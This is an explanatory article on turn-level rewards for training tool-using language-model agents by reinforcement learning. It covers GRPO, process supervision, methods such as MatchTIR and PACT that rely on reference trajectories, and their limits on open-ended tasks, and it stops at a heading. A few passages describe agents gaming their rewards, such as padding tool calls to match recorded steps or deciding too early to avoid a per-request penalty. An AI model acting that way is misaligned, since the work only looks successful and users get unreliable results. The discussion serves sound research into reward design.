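# Turn-level rewards for AI agents on open-ended tasks without reference trajectories

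## What is a turn-level reward, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A turn-level reward is a score for one step of an AI agent's work, rather than for the finished job. The agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the tool returns a result that the model uses to continue. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* that most of this training has relied on a single score per attempt. A single score doesn't show which turns helped, and turn-level rewards are meant to supply that information.

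### A report, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on whether congestion charges have made city air cleaner. In its first turn, the agent searches for "congestion charge air quality" and gets a page of links. In the second, it opens a newspaper article. In the third, it searches for roadside pollution measurements and finds a monitoring study, the one source the report will rely on. It reads the study in the fourth turn and writes the report in the fifth. The whole sequence, from request to report, is a trajectory, or rollout.

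A five-turn trajectory is short for an agent. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a trajectory, Zhang (2026) gives the usual range as 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

In the notation of Wei and colleagues, turn $k$ has a state $s_k$, which is the conversation so far, an action $a_k$, which is what the model writes together with any tool result, and a reward $R_k$, which is a number. The policy is the model itself, regarded as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

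$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{k} R_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. If every $R_k$ is zero except the last, the agent has only an outcome reward: one score, for the report. If the earlier terms carry scores of their own, the agent has turn-level rewards.

An agent sees only part of the information relevant to its task. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a text adventure game in which the agent types "go south" and learns that it is standing in front of a garden, while the full state of the game stays hidden. A web agent is in a similar position. Its third turn gave it new information but changed nothing in the world. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on crediting agents' actions, treats gaining information as a separate type of progress,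 because an agent often needs information before it can act. A scorer that checks only for completed subgoals will miss this progress.

### Group-relative advantages, with numbers

Training algorithms rarely use raw scores. They use advantages, which measure how much better an attempt scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the model's actions in that attempt more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push. An older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, typically of comparable size to the first, which learns to predict scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

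$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation. An attempt's advantage therefore depends only on how its score compares with those of other attempts at the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt.

Take four attempts at the congestion report, with a grader who gives 1 to an acceptable report and 0 to any other.

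| Attempt | What the agent did | Score | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the monitoring study, read it, reported it correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Found the same study with the same search, misread a table, reported the opposite | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Never found the study and relied on newspaper articles | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Found the study, ran the same search three more times, then wrote a good report | 1 | +1 |

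The mean score is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 away from it, so the population standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" without specifying the formula. The sample version, which divides by three instead of four, gives advantages of about ±0.87, but the argument below does not depend on the choice. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

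GRPO then assigns the attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt, across all its turns. Text returned by a tool gets no advantage, since the model did not write it. Two other terms limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting model, but neither distinguishes a good turn from a bad one.

### What one shared number gets wrong

In attempt 2, the search that found the key source receives −1, the same as the misreading. In attempt 1, the same search receives +1. A single training step therefore pushes the probability of that search both up and down, for reasons unrelated to the search itself.

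In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in agents that search with both text and images. They counted a tool call in a failed attempt as wrongly punished if a sufficiently similar call appeared in a successful attempt at the same question. At a moderate similarity threshold of about 0.5, more than half of the failed attempts contained such a call, and more than half of all tool calls in failed attempts met the criterion. Successful and failed attempts clearly overlap a lot, but these figures probably overstate how many calls were wrongly punished. A match shows that a call was compatible with success, not that it contributed. For example, an agent that opens every attempt with the same useless search would produce many matches.

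Attempt 4 has the reverse problem. Its three repeated searches returned nothing new, but each receives +1 because the report turned out well. *TRIAGE* addresses both errors by adjusting the GRPO advantage of each action according to a label from a language model, such as useful exploration or harmful repetition. Its experiments suggest that the second error matters more, since most of the improvement over plain GRPO came from catching bad actions in successful attempts, and less came from sparing useful actions in failed ones. The resulting agents also needed 10.4% fewer turns to finish in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 14.8% fewer in WebShop, a simulated online store.

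GRPO's signal is not wrong on average, although within failed attempts its error is a bias, as Dong and colleagues call it. The key search appears in three of the four attempts and receives +1, −1 and +1, for a net of +1. Over enough groups, a turn that raises the odds of a good report will appear more often in attempts that beat the average, and training will favour it. But because all turns in an attempt share one number, training needs more samples, especially when trajectories are long. In a trajectory of 60 turns, the luck or error of the other 59 obscures the contribution of any one. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

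Actions that are merely wasteful are harder to train out. A repeated search that neither helps nor harms the report gets advantages that average near zero, so training doesn't discourage it, however many attempts the developer runs. One obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes such a reward for an agent that may request findings before it makes a clinical decision. The reward is the value of the final decision minus a fixed penalty per request. This discourages unnecessary requests in general, but the model still gets no information about which request changed the decision. An agent can raise its average reward by deciding after one request, because this keeps the penalty low and the decision is often right, but such decisions are unreliable in the cases where the missing findings matter.

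### Scoring the turns themselves

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each turn contributed to the result. Some methods divide the final score among the turns, while others score each turn separately. GRPO needs little change to use separate scores, and *DeepSeekMath* already included a version that does. A scorer grades every step of every attempt, the algorithm normalises the grades across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised grades for its own step and all later steps. Suppose the normalised grades for the last three turns of attempt 2 are +1 for the search that found the source, +0.5 for reading the study and −1 for the report that got the finding backwards. The sums are then +0.5 for the search, −0.5 for the reading and −1 for the report, so the search is rewarded even though the attempt failed.

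Wei and colleagues ran a fairly direct test of whether turn-level rewards help in practice, using an agent that had one turn to search Wikipedia and one to answer a trivia question. They compared a reward for the final answer only, a single total that also included rewards for the search turn, and separate rewards for each turn. The share of exactly correct answers was 0%, 33% and 50% respectively. The last two results are the more informative comparison, because both methods included rewards for the search turn and differed in whether the algorithm received them separately. The 0% result is less informative because that agent also scored zero for tool use, so its training had collapsed. An ordinary outcome-only run would have been a fairer comparison.

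The same group found a smaller gain in a second experiment, which used PPO, allowed up to four turns, and had a language model rate each turn to provide the turn-level rewards. These rewards raised average exact-match accuracy across seven question-answering datasets from 43.2% to 44.7%. Wang and Ammanabrolu likewise found that frequent turn-level rewards speed up training, while final performance and stability depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. The first group's version of GRPO also has a practical limit. It samples new alternatives at every turn, so the number of trajectories grows as $G^{K-1}$. With groups of four, the five-turn congestion report would require 256 trajectories.

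The idea of scoring steps is older than agents of this kind. In 2022 and 2023 it was studied in mathematics under the name of process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that process-based and outcome-based feedback gave similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school problems. But training directly against final answers left reasoning errors in at least 12.4% of the solutions whose answers were right, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on those labels picked correct solutions out of many candidates more reliably than one trained on final answers. They did not train the solver by reinforcement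 learning. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes later work that replaced most of the human labels with cheaper ones, for instance by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer.

Mathematics was a favourable place to start because a competent person can usually tell whether an algebraic step is valid. Uesato and colleagues' annotators also had a correct solution in front of them while they judged. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that correctness is much less clear-cut for an agent's actions. For example, it is hard to say whether opening the newspaper article in turn 2 was correct.

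### Open-ended tasks, and what a reward can be checked against

Unlike the trivia questions, the congestion report has no short known answer. An open-ended task has many acceptable results, many acceptable paths to them, and no mechanical check of the steps in between. Research reports are the standard example. *RubricEM* (2026) observes that they lack exact answer verifiers and that their quality depends on many interlocking decisions along a long trajectory. Two excellent reports on congestion charges might share no sources and differ in emphasis. Many tasks lie between the extremes, with one right answer and many ways to reach it.

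Any score has to come from a comparison, and the search in turn 3 could be compared with several things. The most precise is a reference trajectory, a recorded sequence of actions that the developer treats as correct. MatchTIR, a baseline in *HiDiffTIR* (2026), rewards turns by aligning the agent's tool calls with such a trajectory. A reference answer is less precise because it specifies only the result the agent should reach. If the question had a known answer, the scorer could check whether the search brought the agent closer to it.

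Written criteria, or rubrics, require neither a reference trajectory nor a reference answer. A rubric for the report might require it to cite measured pollution levels and to separate the effect of the charge from that of cleaner engines. According to *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), rubrics are appealing because they break the quality of an open-ended text into points that a grader can check. Rubrics were first used to grade finished answers, and *Dr.Credit* (2026) extends them to turns by checking whether a turn added evidence for some criterion.

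A scorer can also rely on a model's judgement. A process reward model learns to score intermediate steps from labelled examples, while an LLM judge is a general language model prompted with what to assess. The remaining option is to compare steps instead of giving each an absolute score, for example by judging which of two searches was better to run at a given point. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe reward models trained on pairs of steps labelled only with which step is preferable.

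In practice, developers mix these standards. An LLM judge can be given a rubric or a reference answer, and it is then easy to lose track of how much of the score depends on that document and how much on the model's own assessment. The following questions cover each standard in turn, starting with the reference trajectory.

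## Why do supervised turn-level rewards need a reference trajectory?

A supervised reward measures how close the agent came to a target the developer already knows is correct. To score every turn this way, the developer needs a target for each turn and a rule that pairs the agent's turn with its target. A reference answer provides a target only for the last turn, while a reference trajectory also covers the earlier turns because it lists the calls that worked in a previous run of the task, usually by a stronger model.

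Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Paris to Rome. The recorded run has two calls, `search_flight(from=Paris, to=Rome)` and then `book(id=17)`. A developer who knew only that flight 17 should end up booked could check the booking but would have nothing to check the search against. With the recorded run, a short program can check both. Matching the agent's calls to the recorded ones can be hard, though, because an agent working freely may make three calls where the record has two.

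### Replaying the record one step at a time

The simplest way to pair the agent's calls with recorded ones is to keep the agent on the recorded path. The developer splits the recorded run into single-step exercises. Each exercise shows the agent the conversation so far, exactly as recorded, and asks for the next call, which is then compared with the next call in the record. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models on 4,000 tool-use examples and split the multi-step ones this way. They write that rewarding each step is valid because their data includes ground-truth calls at each step. Their score adds up agreement on tool names, parameter names and parameter values, rescales the total to run from −3 to 3, and adds a point for correct format.

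Other methods also need the recorded call, but they differ in how harshly they grade departures from it. *SpaceTools* (2025), a paper on spatial reasoning, describes a baseline in which a well-formatted call earns 1 if its name and arguments exactly match a trace recorded from Claude, and 0 otherwise. The tools don't run during this training. According to *MATCH* (2026), the Tool-Zero method varies the strictness of the comparison as training proceeds.

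Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Google Cloud AI Research and UCLA, replaced the field-by-field comparison with plain text similarity. Their model writes some private reasoning and then an action, and the action earns

$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ counts the elements in matching blocks of the model's action and the expert's, and $T$ is the combined length of the two. Badly formatted output earns −1. The reasoning gets no score of its own, so the model can think in whatever way it likes provided its action resembles the expert's.

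Comparing text with a reference character by character gives partial credit on a continuous scale, but it rewards similar wording rather than correct meaning. If the reference is "Paris to Rome", then "Paris to Milan" scores 0.67 and "Rome from Paris" scores 0.36, even though "Rome from Paris" describes the right trip.

Even so, the method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on competition-level mathematics tests from 24.6% to 27.6%. Deng and colleagues trained the model on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1. Training on final answers alone left the average at 24.5%. Giving one similarity score to the whole solution raised it to 25.9%, so somewhat more than half of the gain came from scoring step by step. The gain also depended on discarding exercises on which all the model's attempts scored about the same; without that filter,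 the average was 24.7%.

In software engineering, the same group turned 5,000 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step exercises. The resulting model fixed 14.8% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when it was told which files to edit. SWE-Gym-7B, which started from the same base model and learned by imitation, fixed 8.4%, but it was trained on a different set of trajectories.

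Training a model to copy recorded runs, which is called supervised fine-tuning, can make the model worse when the dataset is small. Qian and colleagues tested their models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% before training, 36.5% after copying the 4,000 examples, and 58.4% after reinforcement learning on the same examples. Deng and colleagues' model likewise fell from 24.6% to under 17% after copying DeepSeek R1's solutions. In these experiments, the recorded runs were more useful for scoring the model's output than as text for it to copy.

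With replay, however, the agent never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because in every exercise the expert has already done the earlier steps correctly.

### MatchTIR: pairing the calls afterwards

Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, let the agent work through the whole task and pair its calls with the recorded ones afterwards. Their scorer first compares every call the agent made with every call in the record. If the tool names differ, the similarity is 0. If they agree, it is

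$$S = \frac{1 + S_{pn} + S_{pc}}{2 + n}.$$

The 1 in the numerator is for the correct tool name. $S_{pn}$ is the number of parameter names the two calls share divided by the number that appear in either call, $S_{pc}$ is the number of recorded parameters whose values the agent got right, and $n$ is the number of parameters in the recorded call. A perfect call scores 1.

Suppose the agent searches Paris to Milan by mistake, then Paris to Rome, and then books flight 17.

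| Agent's call | Similarity to recorded search | Similarity to recorded booking | Reward after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_flight(from=Paris, to=Milan)` | (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| `search_flight(from=Paris, to=Rome)` | (1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `book(id=17)` | 0 | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | 1 |

If the agent received its best similarities, 0.75, 1 and 1, as rewards, it would be rewarded for the Milan search, and it could earn more by repeating near-copies of a recorded call. Qu and colleagues therefore use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The recorded search can pair with only one of the agent's searches, so it pairs with the Rome search, which matches it better. The Milan search has no partner and receives $-\lambda$, a penalty that the main experiments set to zero, so the rewards are 0, 1 and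 1. When a turn contains several calls, its reward is the average of their rewards, so padding a turn with useless calls lowers it.

The pairing ignores order, so an agent that guessed the number 17 and booked before searching would earn the same two points. However, tool names must match those in the record. If the agent booked the same flight through a different tool, say `reserve_seat(flight=17)`, the call would earn nothing, although the user would have a valid ticket. Only the separate reward for the final answer could reflect the success. That reward measures word overlap with a known answer, so MatchTIR needs a reference answer as well as a reference trajectory.

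A softer version replaces the one-to-one pairing with optimal transport, which moves one set of weights onto another while keeping the total dissimilarity between matched calls as low as possible. In this example, each of the agent's three calls has a weight of 1/3, and each of the two recorded calls has a weight of 1/2. The Rome search puts all of its weight on the recorded search, leaving 1/6 for the Milan search to fill. The Milan search therefore earns 1/6 × 0.75 = 0.125, while the Rome search and the booking earn 0.33 each. The solver that Qu and colleagues use approximates this solution, so its figures would differ slightly.

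### From turn rewards to advantages

MatchTIR then adds two advantages together. The trajectory-level advantage is GRPO's, computed on the sum of an attempt's rewards, including the one for the final answer. For the turn-level advantage, MatchTIR sums the rewards from a given turn onward, multiplying each by 0.9 for every turn of delay, and compares the result with the other attempts' sums at the same turn number. Every token the model wrote in that turn receives the combined advantage.

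Comparing attempts by turn number has an odd consequence. Suppose the attempt above is in a group of two with a direct attempt that immediately searched Paris to Rome, then booked and answered, and both final answers score 1. Each attempt totals 3, so the trajectory-level advantages are zero and only the turn-level advantages remain.

| Turn | Attempt with the Milan search | Discounted sum | Advantage | Direct attempt | Discounted sum | Advantage |
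|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milan search | 2.44 | −1 | Rome search | 2.71 | +1 |
| 2 | Rome search | 2.71 | +1 | Booking | 1.90 | −1 |
| 3 | Booking | 1.90 | +1 | Answer | 1.00 | −1 |
| 4 | Answer | 1.00 | +1 | (finished) | | |

The Milan search rightly gets −1, but the direct attempt also gets −1 for a correct booking, only because it is closer to the end and has less reward left to collect. (When only one attempt reaches a turn, MatchTIR sets the baseline to zero, which is why turn 4 gets +1.) Any penalty above zero would fix the problem in this group. The total for the attempt with the Milan search would fall below 3, the trajectory-level advantages would become −1 and +1, and the combined advantages would be −2, 0, 0 and 0 for that attempt and +2, 0 and 0 for the direct one.

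Qu and colleagues trained with groups of 16, where the distortion would usually be smaller, and it evidently did not dominate training. Their 8-billion-parameter agent made 1,373 tool calls on the test tasks after training, down from 1,593 before, and the share of successful calls rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

### How much the matching helped

The training data came from FTRL, a collection of more than 2,000 automatically built tool-use tasks. Qu and colleagues tested on held-out FTRL tasks, on BFCL and on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that require a chain of tools. These are the averages over the three benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen3 model:

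| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.78 | 33.99 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 31.32 | 34.92 |
| ToolRL's score, applied to the whole trajectory | 31.82 | 35.36 |
| MatchTIR, soft matching | 34.45 | 38.54 |
| MatchTIR, one-to-one matching | 36.07 | 39.92 |

MatchTIR beat GRPO by five points on the larger model, and two differences contributed to the gap. MatchTIR's scorer used the recorded calls as well as the final answer, and MatchTIR assigned credit turn by turn. Qu and colleagues separated these effects with an ablation, in which they removed parts of the method. On the FTRL tasks, the larger model scored 34.63 with a reward for the answer alone. Adding the matching rewards to the total, while still giving every turn the same advantage, raised this to 36.86, and adding separate turn-level advantages raised it to 39.28. So roughly half of the improvement came from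 having the recorded calls and half from assigning credit turn by turn, though the FTRL test set has only 200 questions and chance could account for part of either step. The answer reward still mattered, since the full method scored only 36.96 without it.

Qu and colleagues also report that MatchTIR helps most on long tasks. The larger model's score rose from 34.9 to 49.2 on tasks that need 8 to 11 tool calls, and from 29.6 to 33.8 on tasks that need one to three. Because these gains are measured against the untrained model, they don't show how much of the extra gain on long tasks an ordinary outcome reward would have produced.

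Qu and colleagues suggest that one-to-one matching beat soft matching because soft matching rewards near misses, such as a call with one wrong parameter, which fail when the tool runs. This is plausible but incomplete, because one-to-one matching also rewards near misses when no better match is available. An agent that searched only for Milan would still receive 0.75. The two methods also differ in scale. In a worked example from the paper, with five correct calls and one wrong one, the turn rewards total 5 under one-to-one matching and about 0.85 under soft matching, while the final answer is worth 1 in both. Soft matching therefore gives the recorded calls much less weight relative to the answer, which alone might explain some of the difference in performance.

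Raising the penalty for unmatched calls from 0 to 1 led the agent to solve more sub-questions per tool call, but a slightly smaller share of the sub-questions overall. Qu and colleagues think this is because a heavy penalty discourages exploratory calls that the agent sometimes needs.

The evidence that free runs are better than replayed steps is also mixed. With ToolRL's score as the reward, Qu and colleagues got 34.41 on FTRL from full multi-turn runs and 28.41 from recorded runs cut into steps. With a reward based on the share of tool calls that succeed, the steps scored higher, with 37.92 against 36.03 for the full runs.

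*HiDiffTIR* keeps MatchTIR's matching but gives more weight to recorded calls that most attempts in the group get wrong. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.25 on FTRL and 51.26 on ToolHop, compared with MatchTIR's 39.28 and 46.16. The difficulty weights need no extra supervision, as the paper says, but the rewards they multiply still come from ground-truth calls.

### How tightly to hold the agent to the record

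*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes reference trajectories easy to produce by creating them before the user request. Its pipeline picks a chain of compatible tools and fills in the arguments, then a language model writes a request that the chain would satisfy. A turn, which can contain several calls, earns 1 if the agent's calls include every recorded call for that turn with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count towards a turn only if the turn itself matched the record.

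As an appendix proves, this means that if at least one attempt in the group matches the recorded trajectory at a given turn, every attempt that departs from it there gets a negative advantage, however well its later turns go. Zhou and colleagues present this as a strength and call such departures "distractors". That is reasonable in a rigid environment, where a wrong step usually ruins the following ones. But when a task has two good routes, the same proof implies that training will suppress the unrecorded one.

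Even with these custom-made references, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.75% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks when each turn was rewarded only for its own match. It scored 35.25% with plain GRPO and 37.50% with the full method, which also credits a matching turn for later successes.

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues at IBM, 2026) also uses recorded calls, but combines them into one score for the whole trajectory, so it gives no turn-level reward. The score depends on how many recorded steps the agent covered and whether it respected their dependencies, so an agent that booked before searching would lose credit that MatchTIR would give it. Smaller terms reward correct tool names and argument values. Another term, which needs no recording, checks that each tool exists and that each call has the required parameters and runs without error. This check can catch a malformed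 booking, but not a search for flights to Milan.

Rewarding coverage alone encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance to match a recorded step. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty once the agent exceeds 1.5 times the recorded number of calls, rounded up. For the flight task this budget is three calls, so the detour through Milan is not penalized. A recorded run can evidently be a poor guide to how many calls to make, even when it is a good guide to which ones. With the budget set to exactly the recorded number, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.4 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 29.0 under the looser budget and 25.0 with no such penalty. The exact budget also did worse than no penalty on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, though it did better on a third benchmark, T-Eval.

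### Where the targets run out

All these methods need a record that divides cleanly into steps. Deng and colleagues name this as the main constraint on their approach, which they expect to be less effective where expert demonstrations are scarce or the work doesn't divide into discrete actions. MatchTIR also needs tool calls with fields that a program can compare. Qu and colleagues contrast such calls with search queries, which may have many equally valid wordings, so no single query can serve as the target.

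MatchTIR relies on ground-truth trajectories. Its statement of limitations gives "deep research" as an example of a task the method cannot yet handle, because the correct parameters and reasoning steps are hard to determine or verify.

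## Why do reference trajectories fail on open-ended tasks?

Recorded runs have other weaknesses besides the lack of a single correct search query. Each shows one good path where there may be several, and covers only the situations that arose along that path. Someone also has to produce each run and confirm that it is right. These weaknesses are probably worse on open-ended tasks, but most of the evidence comes from tasks whose results a program can check, because those are the tasks that have recorded runs.

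### Several good paths, one record

*When Privileged Guidance Misaligns* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, that completed its task by moving alarm clock 1, while the recorded solution moved alarm clock 2. In other cases, the agent succeeded using a different but equally valid receptacle. A scorer that compares actions with the recorded solution would give these successful attempts lower scores.

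It is harder to say how much this harms training. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on DepthBench, its own set of tasks that need chains of up to six tool calls. With ToolRL's score, which compares calls with a recorded run, the model solved 15% of the tasks that needed two calls, 17% of those that needed three, 24% of those that needed four, and none that needed five or six. The paper attributes this to the score penalizing valid alternatives to the recorded run, which multiply as chains get longer.

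Their other results make this explanation doubtful. They also tried a reward that used no recorded run and checked only the format, the tool names and parameters, and the final answer. It produced almost the same figures: 15%, 20%, 22%, and then none. That reward can't have penalized alternative paths, so something else probably accounts for much of ToolRL's failure. The published percentages imply that the test set had only about ten tasks at each of the two greatest depths.

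### States outside the record

A recorded action is known to be right only in the state where someone took it. If an agent in WebShop, a simulated online store, has opened the wrong product page, its best move is to go back, but a recorded run that never opened that page doesn't include that move.

Liu and colleagues measured how often agents in training were in a state that the record covered. They call a turn matched if the agent's state is compatible with the state before some recorded action, and if the agent could take that action now. Compatibility means something different in each environment:

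| Environment | What has to agree | Matched turns |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The agent's location and what it holds, plus the place and condition of the objects the record relies on | 20.2% |
| WebShop | On a results page, the target product is visible; on a product page, it is the target and no wrong option is selected | 53.9% |
| FTRL | The tool calls so far, with their results, are exactly those at some point in the record | 41.2% |

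The FTRL figure falls to 27.3% when the first turn is excluded, since the agent has made no calls at that point and can match the start of the record automatically. WebShop also had automatic matches because its rule accepted every turn on the search page. About 46% of the remaining turns matched.

These percentages don't measure how often the agent was right. The agent may still do something foolish on a matched turn, or make the best available move on an unmatched one. The FTRL rule is also strict. Suppose the agent from the flight example searches Paris to Milan before it searches Paris to Rome. Its results now include a fact that isn't in the record, so every later turn counts as unmatched, even the one where the recorded booking is the right next call. The record could therefore be useful more than 41% of the time, and MatchTIR's pairing would reward that booking.

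Liu and colleagues studied when to trust a recorded solution as guidance. They use it for self-distillation, in which a copy of the agent's model, called the teacher, is given a finished attempt with extra information in its prompt, here that solution. The teacher assigns probabilities to the words the agent already wrote, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's. On unmatched turns, they switch this guidance off and train only on the GRPO advantage from the final result.

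They tested the idea directly on 400 unmatched ALFWorld turns where the agent had made useful progress. Adding the record to the teacher's prompt lowered the average log-probability of the agent's action by 0.052. On 400 matched turns where the agent agreed with the record, it raised the average by 0.017. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.134 to +0.001, so it just includes no effect, and most of the harm came from a small minority of turns. The training results are clearer. These are success rates on ALFWorld for a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

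| Turns that received guidance from the record | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO only) | 71.7% |
| All | 74.6% |
| Unmatched turns only | 75.0% |
| Random turns, as many as were matched | 72.3% |
| Matched turns only | 83.6% |
| Matched turns only, with the current state and the applicable recorded step spelled out | 86.5% |

Guidance on unmatched turns alone did not make the agent worse than plain GRPO, but adding it to guidance on matched turns removed most of the benefit, which is a good reason to leave it out. Each result comes from one training run, and the advantage of guiding only matched turns was much smaller on FTRL, where a 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.99 with guidance on matched turns only and 43.56 with guidance on all turns.

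With selective guidance, about 59% of turns on FTRL went back to sharing a single score with the rest of their attempt, which is the problem that turn-level rewards were supposed to solve.

### No correct query

Liu and colleagues built WebShop's recorded solutions with a program that knew the target product, so each solution begins by searching for the product's full name, such as "VanciLin Mens Casual Leather Fashion Slip-on Loafers". An agent that has only the shopper's requirements couldn't be expected to write this query, and there is no reason it should. Liu and colleagues therefore ignore the wording of searches when they match states.

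They can do so because the store contains a target product, and a program can check whether the search led to it. The congestion report has no target document, so a query that finds a study of Stockholm may be as useful as one that finds a study of London, or more useful, depending on what the agent does with the results.

Comparing states is also difficult. Under the FTRL rule, an agent that reads a different study from the one in the record will never match the record again, even if both studies contain the same finding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact rules are hard to write for free-form dialogue or raw images, and suggest that a model could extract the state and match it approximately. The training signal would then depend on which studies that model treats as equivalent.

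### Producing and checking the record

The reference trajectories in these experiments were easy to obtain. ALFWorld comes with a solution to every training task, with an average length of six actions. A program wrote the trajectories for WebShop, and FTRL includes its own tool calls. Even so, 34 of FTRL's 2,215 training tasks had no usable trajectory. Kulkarni and colleagues add that developers have to regenerate trajectories whenever a tool's interface changes.

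For simple tasks, a developer can catch a bad record by running it, as Liu and colleagues did with the ALFWorld solutions before using them. For a research report, rerunning the recorded searches shows only that the links still open. An expert would have to do the research, and someone else would have to judge whether the resulting report was good. At a few hours per report, 2,000 records would take one person several years of full-time work.

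### TIER: reward whatever runs

Kulkarni and colleagues' own method, also called TIER, gets rid of the record. The model writes a whole chain of calls, the tools run it, and a program awards up to 10 points, which it then rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

- 1 point if the chain is well formed
- up to 3 points if the tools exist and the parameters have the right names and types, with deductions of 0.25 for each mismatch
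- 1 point if every call runs without error
- 5 points if the final answer is the expected one

In the flight example, an agent that books flight 17 through `reserve_seat` instead of `book` gets all 10 points, whereas MatchTIR gave that call no credit. An agent that searches for Milan and books a flight there gets 5, because its calls are valid and only the outcome is wrong.

With TIER's reward, the model solved at least 90% of DepthBench tasks at every depth. A reward for format and final answer alone reached 94% on tasks with one call but about 1% on tasks with two. The gap was much smaller on BFCL, where the model scored 68.9% with TIER, 66.3% with the simpler reward, and 64.3% without training. Training with ToolRL's score lowered the result to 37.3%. This is strange because Qian and colleagues reported a large improvement on the same leaderboard when they introduced that score. They used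 a different model and training data, but the comparison with the simpler reward is still safer to rely on.

TIER computes one score for the whole chain, so unlike a comparison with the recorded run, it doesn't show which call was at fault. An agent that tries Milan before Rome still gets full marks. The training covered only a single turn, in which the model wrote its calls before seeing any results. Kulkarni and colleagues leave multi-turn training to future work and note that TIER assumes tools that are cheap and safe to run repeatedly.

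### PACT: keep the record away from the agent

*PACT* (Du, Luo et al., 2026) still uses recorded runs but ties the agent to them less closely. The agent attempts each task without seeing the recorded run. The training procedure then uses that run in two ways when it updates the model.

First, it serves as context. GRPO limits each update by comparing the probability of a token under the new model with its probability under the old one. PACT computes both probabilities with the recorded run, minus its final answer, in the prompt:

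$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token} \mid \text{task, record, earlier tokens})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{task, record, earlier tokens})}$$

The advantage that multiplies this ratio stays the same, so the record doesn't turn a rewarded action into a punished one. Second, the model practises copying parts of the record. Over training, the weight on the recorded tool calls falls from 0.8 towards 0.2, and the model copies less and less of the recorded reasoning. For about 40% of tasks at each step, PACT leaves the record out of the update so that the model doesn't come to depend on it.

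PACT gave a 4-billion-parameter model an average score of 35.80 on FTRL, BFCL and ToolHop, compared with 32.66 for MatchTIR. The two uses of the record worked best together. In a version without the record-free updates, using the record only as context raised the FTRL score from 31.60 to 31.85, and only copying it lowered the score to 30.18, but doing both raised it to 33.21. Training the model only to copy complete records, with no reinforcement learning, left its average lower than before training.

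PACT makes better use of a record, but it needs one for each task it guides. Du and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, write most of their records and then verified them. PACT also computes its advantages with MatchTIR's scheme, which requires recorded calls too.

### DAgger: a teacher that follows the agent

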